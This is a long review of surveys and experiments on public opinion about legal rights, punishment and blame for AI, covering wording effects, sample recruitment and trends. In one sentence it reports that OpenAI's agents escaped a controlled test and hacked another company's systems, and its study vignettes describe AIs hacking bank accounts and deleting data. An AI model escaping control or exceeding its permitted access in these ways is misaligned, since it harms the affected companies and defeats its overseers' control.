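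Researchers could test whether opinion is less hostile than the averages suggest by asking half of a sample to rate opposite statements, such as "The law should forbid robots from owning property". It would be less hostile if most people rejected both this and the statement that robots should be able to own property. The same test would help gauge support for the American laws against AI personhood, since someone who would not grant a machine personhood may not want a law against it either.

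Asking whether to "forbid" something rather than "allow" it may also affect how people respond to arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which 655 participants in total read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Participants who considered whether to forbid something moved further from their original opinion than those who considered whether to allow it. One proposed reason is that "forbid" makes people cautious, so they rely less on what they already believe. Nobody seems to have tested this with rights for machines. The 2020 participants each read a mixture of phrasings, so their results cannot show whether the cards would persuade more people when a proposal is worded as a ban than when it is worded as a permission.

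### Why the wording mattered less the second time

Most of the wording effects in the 2020 experiment shrank or disappeared after people read the cards. The gap for contracts fell from 0.462 to 0.164, and the gaps for occupation and cruelty fell by more than half. For seven of the rights, Lima and colleagues report no effect of wording in the second round. Only the gap for suing stayed about the same.

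One likely reason is that participants remembered their earlier answers. In the second round, about two-thirds of them saw a new version of any given right, but they had rated the same right only minutes before. Someone who had just rejected the idea of robots making contracts would probably answer similarly the second time, whatever the new wording. The gap would then shrink even if wording had just as much effect on people reading about the idea for the first time.

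The cards may also have reduced the gap themselves. They explained what legal personhood is, so people may have relied less on the proposal's wording to work out what it would involve. For protection from cruelty, if the published gaps are typical, support for the explicit version rose from about −0.18 to about +0.05, while support for the other two fell slightly. This would suggest that the cards made people more comfortable with calling this protection a right, even though average support for the protection barely changed. That is plausible because the cards were about who can hold rights and did not discuss cruelty. But the published gaps are minimums, and chance could explain a good part of the change.

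Chance probably also contributed to the drop for contracts, since the largest of eleven gaps tends to shrink through regression to the mean. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the drops for contracts and occupation are both large for groups of this size.

The memory explanation could be tested with the existing data. If people were sticking to their earlier answers, their second ratings should still depend on which version they read first. Lima and colleagues do not report whether the ratings showed this pattern. The answer matters for ordinary surveys, where most people encounter the idea of robot rights for the first time and have no earlier answer to stick to.

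### Human-like language about AI

Lima and colleagues argue from their results that companies should choose their words carefully in manuals and training materials, because wording affects how workers understand the robots they work with. They also see their results as support for the argument that the regulation of AI will depend on which metaphors people use. But they varied the wording of proposals, which is different from describing a robot in a manual or through a metaphor. A more direct test would keep the questions the same and change how the machine is described.

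Anthropomorphic language credits AI with human abilities or presents it as acting by itself, and critics worry that it misleads people about what AI can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied its effect on 815 US adults with no background in computer science. They recruited the participants through Prolific between January and May 2026.

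Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The articles were about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest things to buy or watch). The researchers edited each article into two versions, one describing AI in human-like terms and one in plain terms, while trying to keep the content the same. For example, one version says that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like versions were read by 366 people and the plain ones by 352. Another 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, to check that reading could change people's answers at all.

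The table shows the average change in three of the outcomes, each measured on a five-point scale. The first two columns average the results for the two technologies.

| Outcome | Human-like wording | Plain wording | Articles about dangers | Bayes factor for no effect of human-like wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.40 | 8.2 |
| Testing can make AI safe | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.32 | 8.0 |
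| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.14 | 7.1 |

A Bayes factor is the probability of getting the observed data if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting them if another is. The 8.2 in the first row means the data are about eight times as probable if human-like wording has no effect as if it has the kind of effect the researchers specified. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong, and one between a third and 3 is inconclusive.

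When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, twelve of the thirteen outcomes had Bayes factors above 3 in favour of no effect. The evidence on the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. When they analysed each technology separately, several outcomes were inconclusive, but none showed even moderate evidence of an effect.

The strength of this evidence depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues allowed for effects of roughly half a point on a five-point scale, so their experiment is much better at ruling out effects of about that size than smaller ones. When they allowed for effects half as large, the number of outcomes with moderate evidence of no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. They describe the results as generally consistent across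 these settings, which is fair in that no outcome switched to favouring an effect. They also acknowledge that human-like language might matter more when people encounter it repeatedly over months or years.

The articles about dangers clearly changed opinions about AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and about safety testing (37). The researchers found the evidence on loss of control inconclusive. However, the later questions on this subject were more extreme than the earlier ones, for instance asking whether humans may become unable to turn AI off, so agreement fell in every group. It fell by only 0.14 points among people who had read about dangers, and by more than half a point on average among the others. The articles therefore probably did make people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been.

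The experiment did not measure views on legal rights or on how people should treat AI. The closest outcome was how much responsibility the AI itself bears for harm, and human-like wording made no clear difference to that either. Such wording might affect views on rights more than views on jobs or safety testing, since people are more willing to treat a machine well when they believe it has feelings.

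### Wording a proposal and wording a description

The two experiments suggest that wording affects people's responses mainly when it changes the substance of what they read or judge. The 2020 experiment reworded the proposal itself, and adding the word "right" turned a view about cruelty into a claim about what a machine is owed. The 2026 experiment kept the questions the same and reworded only the descriptions, which still gave the same information. Most participants had also used chatbots, so they probably already had their own idea of what AI is like, and a few different verbs may not have changed it.

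The Corion experiments fit this pattern. They changed the facts about the machine and shifted people's moral views, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only the vocabulary and found almost no effect. If this is right, writing that a chatbot "thinks" will raise its moral standing less than a credible report that it can suffer.

However, the studies differ in too many ways for a precise comparison. They took place six years apart, and AI became far more familiar in that time. They also measured different opinions. Finally, the 2026 experiment could have missed effects as small as some of those in the 2020 experiment, such as the gain of about 0.1 from calling a machine "fully autonomous".

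The 2020 results suggest that the public would more readily accept a rule against cruelty to robots than a right for robots with the same practical effect. The European Parliament softened its text on electronic persons in a similar way, but nobody tested public reaction to either version.

To test the wording of both the description and the proposal, researchers could describe the same machine to people in either human-like or plain language, then ask them to rate a ban on cruelty to it, a right against cruelty or a right to own property. Human-like language might affect support for protection from cruelty more than support for property rights, because it can suggest that the machine has feelings.

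## Whether people want AI itself held responsible

Surveys find far more support for holding AI responsible for harm than for giving it rights. On average, people want some punishment for machines that do harm but oppose letting them own property, which a machine would need in order to pay a fine. Whether these views contradict each other depends on what people mean by punishment, which the studies so far have mostly not established.

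### Why liability can require property

A robot that owns nothing cannot pay compensation or a fine. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020, journal version 2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues therefore treat assets as a precondition for making machines liable under civil law, which compensates victims. They think criminal law, which punishes offenders, requires machines to have some physical independence. Prison, for instance, takes away a freedom of movement that most machines never had.

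Neither condition is strictly necessary. A court could order the destruction of a robot that had never been free to go anywhere. The owner's insurance could compensate victims, as Professor Mik suggests in the Chinese University Bulletin (2021). A machine therefore needs its own property only if the law requires the machine itself to pay, as with a fine.

### The experiment on punishing machines

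Lima and colleagues recruited 3,315 US residents through Mechanical Turk and repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read about an offence in either medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". Participants rated how responsible the offender was, how aware it was of its actions, and how much they wanted it punished, using a four-point scale that probably ran from 0 to 3, judging by the published means.

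| Mean rating (0 to 3) | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Should be punished | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted machines punished less than humans, but still to a fair degree, even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. They assigned slightly more blame and punishment to autonomous machines than to supervised ones. Whether the machine was a robot or a program made almost no difference.

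The average was 1.42, but people were deeply split. The standard deviation was 1.28, which on a scale from 0 to 3 is possible only if about 70% of people chose either 0 or 3. By the same arithmetic, between 27% and 37% wanted the most punishment the scale allowed, and between 33% and 43% wanted none, so most people wanted at least some punishment.

Before reading about the offence, participants assigned to a machine also answered general questions about punishing machines and about what machines should be allowed to have. The table shows the average answer to each question and how closely the answers were related to wanting the machine punished.

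| Question | Mean (−2 to +2) | Correlation with wanting punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Would punishment give the machine what it deserves? | −0.89 | 0.28 |
| Would it deter the machine from future offences? | −0.75 | 0.34 |
| Could the machine learn from its wrongdoing? | +0.55 | −0.02 |
| Should machines be able to hold assets? | −0.96 | 0.11 |
| Should they have some physical independence? | −0.55 | 0.21 |

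People opposed assets about as firmly as in the 2020 rights experiment. They also doubted that punishment would achieve two of its usual purposes.

Respondents were more hopeful that machines could learn from their mistakes, and Lima and colleagues suggest that reform may be the crucial part of why people want to punish them. Their own correlations count against this, because people who thought machines could reform were no more in favor of punishing them than people who did not. Belief in deterrence was the best of the five predictors of support for punishment.

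The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Participants said whether machines should hold assets before they had read about anyone being harmed. Some might have answered differently if the question had come afterwards and had mentioned a victim waiting for compensation.

### Duties for AI that has experiences

The 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues also asked about duties. Respondents again had to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience.

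| The AI system should... | Public: agree / disagree | AI researchers: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| be held accountable for its actions | 77% / 10% | 74% / 13% |
| have a responsibility to treat all other beings well | 85% / 6% | 81% / 8% |

Among the researchers, 71% also agreed that such a system should be expected to behave with integrity, honesty and fairness. The public agreed more strongly on average (1.27 versus 0.96 on a scale from −2 to +2).

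Duties were much more popular than any of the protections or freedoms in the same survey. For example, about half of the public opposed freeing the AI from others' control. If the same roughly 340 people answered both questions, as the sample sizes suggest, at least 28% wanted the AI to be accountable for its actions but not free to choose them. This may be reasonable, since employees are accountable for their conduct even though they take instructions.

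The survey did not define "held accountable", which could mean that the AI pays damages, or that someone investigates it and then corrects it or switches it off. The survey had no question about property. It also had no question about accountability for AI without subjective experience, so it cannot show whether imagining an AI with experiences made people more willing to hold it responsible.

### Whom people blame when an AI agent causes harm

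Newer studies cover AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. In the first experiment, with 50 people, a user asks the AI to make money and the AI decides to do it by hacking. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' blame ratings averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

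A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and told the AI to hack | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Participants shifted blame to the AI when it chose the illegal method, and letting it choose the goal too made no further difference. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when both performed the same action. Adding the AI's developer to the story reduced how much participants saw the user, but not the AI, as a cause of the harm.

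These participants rated each party separately, so they could blame everyone as much as they liked. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and an AI that deleted a company's data. After some training in what counts as legal fault, participants had to divide 100% of it among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself.

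In this experiment, only 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The contrast with the hacking study suggests that many people who blame an AI freely would not assign it legal fault when that means taking fault away from someone else. This is only suggestive, because the two studies used different stories and participants.

Jurors who blamed the AI do not seem to have done so mainly because they thought it had a mind. The share of fault they gave it was only weakly correlated with how much they thought the AI systems they used themselves could plan (0.12) or feel (0.11).

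The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI. Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. Some of this was arithmetic, because scaling up the remaining shares in proportion raises all of them. After allowing for that, 27% of the verdicts still shifted extra fault onto the victim or the user. One juror reasoned that the AI's share should pass to the company that deployed it: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

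Blaming an AI that cannot pay can leave the victim worse off. One juror originally assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If the injury had cost $100,000 and the court had deducted the victim's own share, the victim could have claimed $75,000. If the company had instead taken over the AI's share, the victim could have claimed $90,000.

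Carro and Lagnado ran their experiments before summer 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Later polls focused on companies and governments. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults in September, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults the same month, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted companies and government to manage AI together.

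A British survey asked more directly who should be responsible if an AI agent breaks the law. According to TechRadar's *You could be responsible for what your AI does*, 40% chose the company that built the agent, 25% the service it was accessing and 18% the person using it. A public relations agency for cybersecurity firms gathered the data, so the figures deserve some caution. The published results of these three surveys don't show how many people would blame the AI itself, so we can't tell from them whether the incidents changed that number.

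### Whether these views contradict each other

Lima and colleagues conclude that people contradict themselves, because they want machines punished but will not grant what punishment requires. The averages alone don't establish this, since one group could want punishment while a different group opposes letting machines hold assets.

The correlation of 0.11 mostly rules that out. If the relationship is a straight line, people who wanted no punishment averaged about −1.1 on assets, and those who wanted the most punishment still averaged about −0.8. Many people who wanted the machine punished must therefore also have opposed letting machines own anything.

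These participants could still be consistent if they had in mind a punishment other than a fine. The offences took place in medicine and war, where someone might naturally think of shutting the machine down for good, which doesn't require it to own property. The experiment measured how much participants wanted to punish the machine, but not which punishment they wanted, so it is unclear how many of them held conflicting views.

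Alternatively, people may want to express blame without caring much whether the law can act on it. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer, but the machine that caused the harm is not a suitable one. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research on the desire to punish AI, including an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra that fits this idea. Participants gave up some of their own money so that a computer that had treated them unfairly would get less, although they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

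Eng and Yam report in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* that people punish machines for wrongdoing but get less of a sense of justice from it than from punishing humans. Ungless and colleagues worry that punishing a developer instead might not satisfy victims either.

People may also want the machine punished as well as the humans behind it, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Participants in the punishment experiment thought that manufacturers, supervisors and others connected with the machine deserved punishment too, and Carro and Lagnado found that mentioning the developer did not make the AI seem less of a cause. So people seem to blame AI even when they are reminded of the company behind it. This may help explain why they refuse to grant AI assets, since they may expect the company to pay the victim whatever happens to the machine.

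The remaining explanation is that people have not thought about where a robot would get the money to pay a fine. They could then easily support fining a robot and oppose letting it own money. This could explain why wanting to punish robots is only weakly linked to accepting that they can own assets. But the link could also be weak because people were thinking of shutdown or just wanted to express blame, so the existing data cannot separate these three explanations.

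### Telling people that a fine requires property

Researchers could separate them better by telling a randomly chosen half of participants that a court can collect a fine from a machine only if the machine owns something. All participants would then say whether a machine that injures someone should be liable, whether it should be able to hold assets, and what should happen to the machine.

If support for letting machines own assets rose, some people had probably wanted legal liability without knowing what it involved. If support for liability fell, they cared more about keeping property away from machines than about holding them liable. If neither changed, ignorance was probably not the main reason for the mismatch, and the answers about what should happen to the machine would help show whether people had shutdown in mind. The experiment should also offer compulsory insurance as an option,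 because otherwise people would get the false impression that a machine must own property before its victims can be paid.

None of the studies described here ran this test, though someone else may have. Nguyen and colleagues came closest, since they told jurors about the AI's legal status and then measured their responses. But they did not mention property, and they removed the AI from the list of parties, so jurors could not keep blaming it. The cards about companies in the 2020 rights experiment raised support for letting machines hold assets, but they presented companies as a precedent and did not explain that a machine might need assets to pay for harm it causes.

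## How many people support legal rights for AI, and why surveys disagree

Published estimates of the share of Americans who support legal rights for AI range from about one in ten to nearly half. The surveys asked about different machines and rights, offered different answer options and recruited different people, so much of the spread probably has little to do with changes in opinion. None of the main surveys found majority support among the general public.

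### The main American figures

The fullest survey series is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, a US research nonprofit, began in 2021. The polling company Ipsos recruits adults to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. In 2021, 37% supported legal rights for sentient AI. In 2023, 38% did, though 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect.

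A June 2026 poll that Noble Predictive Insights conducted for a news service gives a very different impression. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that only 11% of registered voters thought advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, while 77% thought AI should always be a tool that humans control and about 12% were not sure.

A smaller survey from September 2025 included a middle option of limited rights for some very advanced AIs. In Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025), 38% of one group of AI users favoured this option, and 8% thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to humans.

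The table lists these figures alongside results from two surveys that asked about narrower forms of legal status or protection. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021) reports one, and the other is the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues. Some questions are paraphrased.

| Survey | People | Question | Answers on offer | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2021 | US adults, matched to the census | Do you support legal rights for sentient AI? | Degrees of agreement and disagreement, or "no opinion" | 37% |
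| AIMS, April–May 2023 | 1,169 US adults, matched to the census | Same | Same | 38% |
| Martínez and Winter, published 2021 | 1,061 US adults from Prolific | Does sentient AI include at least some "persons" whom the law should protect? | Reject, lean against, lean towards, accept, or an "other" answer | 33% |
| Martínez and Winter, published 2021 | Same | Should sentient AI have the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases? | Same | 35% |
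| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | About 340 US adults | Should AI with subjective experience have legal protection from harm and mistreatment? | Five-point agreement scale, or "I don't know" | 48% |
| Verasight, September 2025 | 353 US adults who had used AI for emotional support | Which statement is closest to your view? | No legal rights, limited rights, eventually human-like rights, or not sure | 38% limited, 8% human-like |
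| Noble, June 2026 | 2,585 registered voters | Should AI always be a tool, or should advanced AI eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood? | Tool, eligible, or not sure | 11% |

The surveys also treat undecided people differently. AIMS percentages leave out anyone who chose "no opinion", while the other surveys keep undecided people in the total. If 10% of AIMS participants had no opinion, for example, the 38% would fall to 34% of the whole sample. Leaving out undecided people would raise Verasight's combined support for limited or human-like rights from 46% to 57% but barely change Noble's 11%.

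Verasight's figure is a poor guide to national opinion. Its *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) covered 1,519 adults, but only 353 answered the question on rights. Verasight describes them as people who had used an AI tool for mental-health or emotional support, and it apparently asked no one else the question. The margin of error for this group is 6.8 points, which is too large to show whether limited rights or no rights was the more popular answer.

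People who turn to AI for emotional support are probably more sympathetic to it than other people. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* (2025), 37% thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions. Verasight presents this as a finding about Americans in general, but it comes from only 353 people, apparently those who turn to AI for emotional support. They may also be younger than average, since 72% of people under 30 in the full survey had used AI tools in the past month, compared with 48% of those aged 65 or over.

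### Comparing the questions

The 2023 AIMS figure and the Noble poll's figure differ by 27 points, and the wording alone could explain much of the difference.

AIMS asks about sentient AI, while Noble asked about advanced AI. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a second AIMS survey in 2023, which repeated some of the main survey's statements without the word "sentient". Support for legal rights was about 27%, compared with 38% in the main survey. However, the second survey also emphasised risks and safety, while the main survey had a clear moral framing. People who have just been thinking about the dangers of AI may be less willing to give it rights, so the 11-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of sentience.

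Another likely cause is that Noble's "tool" option combines the view that humans should control AI with the view that AI should have no legal rights. A voter might want people to stay in charge of machines but also let a court act on behalf of a machine that could suffer. Neither of Noble's statements fits her opinion. If control matters more to her, she will choose "tool" and the poll will count her as an opponent of all legal rights. In AIMS she could agree that sentient AI should have legal rights, and even "somewhat agree" would count as support.

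The Noble poll had no middle option either, and Verasight's result suggests that this matters. In Verasight's group, 8% chose human-like rights and nearly five times as many chose limited rights. That 8% is close to Noble's 11%, as would be expected if many voters took "legal rights or personhood" to mean something near full human status. Mike Noble, the polling company's founder, seems to have read the phrase that way too. He told The Center Square that AI would not "basically be considered humans" any time soon. But legal personhood can involve much less than that, as it does for companies.

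AIMS has the opposite problem, because "legal rights" could mean many different things. One participant might agree because he wants a law against tormenting sentient machines, and another because she thinks they should own property. The 38% figure counts both as supporters, although the 2020 experiment by Lima and colleagues found that people react very differently to protection from cruelty and the right to own property.

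The next table shows how the three surveys differ.

| | AIMS, 2023 | Verasight, 2025 | Noble, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question assumes the AI is sentient | Yes | No | No |
| "Tool" is the alternative | No | No | Yes |
| Separate option for limited rights | No | Yes | No |
| Rights in question | Unspecified legal rights | Limited or human-like rights | Legal rights or personhood |
| People | All adults | Users of AI for emotional support | Registered voters |
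| In favour | 38% | 46% in total | 11% |

Any two of these surveys differ in more than one respect, so their three results can't show which differences caused the disagreement. Verasight found more support than AIMS even though Verasight's question didn't assume that AI was sentient. This might be because people find a limited option attractive, or only because people who confide in chatbots view AI favourably. Noble found less support than either, possibly because of the word "tool", the mention of personhood, the restriction to voters or the later date. The randomised experiments show that wording and sentience can both change answers, but they used other questions, so their effects can't simply be subtracted from the gaps between these surveys.

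Two surveys from 2024 found very different levels of support for banning sentient AI. In May, Dreksler and colleagues found that 31% of the public agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed. In late 2024, 66% of AIMS respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that much in six months. Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral answer, asked specifically about government action and used a slightly broader concept than sentience, and any of these differences could have lowered support.

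An experiment could separate the causes of the gap on legal rights. Researchers could randomly vary whether the AI is described as sentient or merely advanced, whether the alternative answer calls it a tool, and whether there is an option for limited rights, which makes eight versions of the question. With 2,400 participants, each feature would be present for 1,200 people and absent for 1,200, enough to detect an effect of about five or six percentage points. Researchers would need a larger sample to test whether the features change each other's effects, for example whether the word "tool" matters less when people are told that the AI can feel pain.

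### How recruitment affects the answers

How researchers recruit participants can change the result even when the questions are identical. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared responses to the third wave of AIMS, collected in November and December 2024. They gave the same questionnaire to 1,099 US adults recruited through Ipsos and 1,510 recruited through Prolific, a platform also used in several of the experiments on how people see AI. They chose Prolific's "representative sample" option, which sets quotas for characteristics such as age and sex.

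The Prolific and Ipsos samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. Prolific participants were more liberal and much more familiar with AI (64% had talked to a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample). Liberal politics and exposure to AI both tend to go with more concern for AI, but Prolific participants expressed less concern than the Ipsos sample. They also saw AI as less threatening, and 57% of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample.

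The nine-point gap on the ban is large enough to matter, but much smaller than the 27-point gap between AIMS and Noble. Recruiting through Prolific probably also lowered Martínez and Winter's figures for personhood and standing, which might have been somewhat higher with Ipsos participants.

Pauketat and colleagues treat the Ipsos figures as more accurate because that sample matched the census more closely. But measured differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so nearly all of it must come from something else about the people who join each panel. The Ipsos panel could also be unusual in ways the census does not record, so its match to the census is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. At least one sample must misrepresent the public on these questions, but the comparison cannot show how accurately the other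 represents it.

### How many people think AI is already sentient

Some participants think questions about sentient AI are about machines that already exist. The Sentience Institute reported that in 2023, 20% of AIMS participants thought some AIs were already sentient, and 10% thought ChatGPT was. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that 17% of the Ipsos sample thought sentient AI already existed, while 45% said it didn't and 38% were not sure. The drop from 20% to 17% could be due to chance. In the Prolific sample, only 11% thought sentient AI already existed.

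People's uncertainty looks different when a survey asks them for a probability. In the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 5%. The average was 16% because a minority gave much higher numbers. The median rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. The median estimate of the chance that AI would never have subjective experience was 25%.

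More people in the 2024 AIMS sample believed that sentient AI already existed than supported eventual eligibility for rights in the 2026 Noble poll. The surveys asked different people different questions, so this doesn't prove that many people who believe AI is sentient reject rights for it. Some probably do, since most AIMS respondents did not support legal rights even for AI assumed to be sentient.

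If more people come to believe that AI is sentient, answers to questions about "advanced AI" may move closer to answers about "sentient AI". The second AIMS survey suggests that the effect might be modest, because its 11-point fall came from a change in framing as well as the removal of the word "sentient". Many people would probably stay opposed whatever they believed about a machine's feelings.

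### Change since 2021

AIMS shows almost no change in support for legal rights between 2021 and 2023, even though ChatGPT was released in between. Each wave surveyed about 1,100 people, so the difference between them has a margin of error of roughly four points. The data therefore rule out a large shift but not a small one.

Other attitudes did change. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared 93 items and indices and found nine significant changes. People felt more threatened by AI, attributed more mental capacity to existing systems, and expressed more moral concern for animal-like companion robots. The team later reported a significant rise in moral concern for AI in general, so the increase may have been wider than the first analysis suggested.

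Support for practical measures did not rise with this concern. Agreement with welfare standards for sentient AI and with treating it respectfully fell slightly, but the declines were not statistically significant. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may become more worried about AI's risks as well as more concerned for its welfare, and that the worry limits support for protecting it. They compare this with attitudes to farmed animals, which have little legal protection even though people acknowledge that they suffer.

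The comparison is plausible, but the survey asks about moral concern for particular kinds of AI, including companion robots, personal assistants and language algorithms, and about legal rights for sentient AI in general. Someone could come to care more about companion robots without changing her mind about legal rights for a hypothetical sentient machine. A better test would ask about moral concern and legal rights for the same companion robot in each wave.

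TBR News Media's *What does the American public really think of AI?* describes two surveys by Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University, one of nearly 500 American adults in March 2021 and one of a similar number in April 2023. The surveys asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. Between the two surveys, people became more confident that AGI was possible and more opposed to giving it the same rights as a human. Opinion on building it stayed weakly favourable.

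However, Jones and Skiena recruited their second sample through Prolific because Google had closed the survey service they used in 2021. In the 2024 AIMS comparison, Prolific participants were less concerned about AI's welfare than Ipsos participants and less supportive of policies and campaigns to benefit sentient AI. If Prolific participants differ from Google's in the same way, the move would have produced more opposition to rights even if public opinion had stayed the same. Nobody can check this directly now that the Google service has closed.

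AIMS is better evidence on change over these two years because it kept the same recruitment method and nearly identical questions. Both results could still be accurate if people became more opposed to giving machines every human right while their support for some unspecified legal right stayed level. Jones and Skiena planned another round with the 2023 methods, which would allow a comparison unaffected by the change of platform.

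Experts do not seem to expect overwhelming public support. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 50 experts estimated what share of citizens would believe that digital minds should have civil rights beyond basic protection from harm. Their median answer was 30%, but they disagreed widely (the standard deviation was 23 points). In the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 36% of the public already agreed that AI with subjective experience should have some civil and political rights.

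The experts thought that material abundance could make people more generous, and that people who formed close or romantic attachments to digital minds might campaign for them. They expected opposition from people who profited from the machines' work or feared losing power. Developers might also train AI systems not to ask for rights, so the public would rarely hear them ask. This would be hard to detect in a poll, because people would seem uninterested in the subject.

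### Age, race and politics

Younger people are more open to legal rights for AI. In the Noble poll, 21% of voters aged 18 to 29 thought advanced AI should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood, the highest share of any age group and nearly twice the overall figure. The 2020 experiment also found more support among younger participants. Neither study can show whether today's young adults will keep these views as they get older.

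Support was higher still among Black voters in the Noble poll, at 24%, with 62% choosing "tool" and 14% not sure. The Center Square does not explain the difference, and the pollsters did not ask respondents for their reasons. Black voters may be younger on average than the rest of the sample, which would explain some of the difference.

The evidence on politics looks contradictory. Liberals were more supportive than conservatives in the 2020 experiment, but the 2026 poll found no party divide, with 11% of Democrats, 11% of Republicans and about 12% of independents supporting eligibility. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, liberals wanted more legal protection for sentient AI and were more likely to regard some of these AIs as persons, but politics made no significant difference to views on whether sentient AI should be able to sue.

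One reason may be that so few people chose rights in the Noble poll. By a rough calculation from Martínez and Winter's regression, about 27% of strongly conservative participants and 40% of strongly liberal ones supported personhood for sentient AI. If the average Democrat and Republican are three steps apart on Martínez and Winter's seven-step political scale, a political effect of the same strength would put Democrats only about three percentage points ahead in a poll where overall support is 11%. Chance could hide most of a gap that small, even with around 1,000 voters from each party.

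Party and ideology are also different measures, since some Democrats are conservative and some Republicans are liberal. The 2020 experiment recorded how strongly people disagreed. A liberal who somewhat disagreed with a right and a conservative who strongly disagreed would have had different scores, but both might have chosen "tool" in 2026. The poll is therefore good evidence that both parties mostly reject legal personhood for AI, but weak evidence that the earlier difference between liberals and conservatives has disappeared.

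### How AI ranks against other groups

Martínez and Winter asked the same questions about nine groups, which helps to show whether people are hostile to AI in particular or reluctant to extend legal status generally. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects each group's welfare and how much it should. They then answered the questions on personhood and lawsuits.

| Group | Law does protect | Law should protect | Difference | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
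|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 62 | 94 | +32 | 91% | 91% |
| Environment | 40 | 85 | +44 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | +32 | 48% | 48% |
| Humans in the next 100 years | 34 | 70 | +36 | 64% | 44% |
| Humans abroad | 39 | 68 | +29 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | +18 | 75% | 82% |
| Humans more than 100 years away | 25 | 63 | +38 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | +26 | 33% | 35% |
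| Corporations | 80 | 48 | −32 | 54% | 67% |

Sentient AI ranked last on personhood and the right to sue, and second from last on desired protection. Participants knew that this AI could feel pleasure and pain, yet they wanted far less protection for it than for animals, and they were less willing to let it sue than to let a corporation sue, which feels nothing. Martínez and Winter reasonably conclude that most people do not think the capacity to feel is enough by itself to qualify an entity for legal status.

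The results can also be read as more favourable to AI. Participants wanted about twice as much protection for sentient AI as they thought it had, and by this ratio AI was more neglected than almost any other group. But ratios exaggerate changes from a low starting point. In points, participants wanted a bigger increase for six of the other eight groups than for AI, and a smaller one only for unions and corporations. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* therefore wrongly suggests that the difference between desired and current protection was larger for AI than for virtually any other group.

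Participants rated the current legal protection of sentient AI at 24 out of 100 on average, though legal systems generally don't protect machines for their own sake. Participants may have been guessing, or thinking of laws that protect an owner's property.

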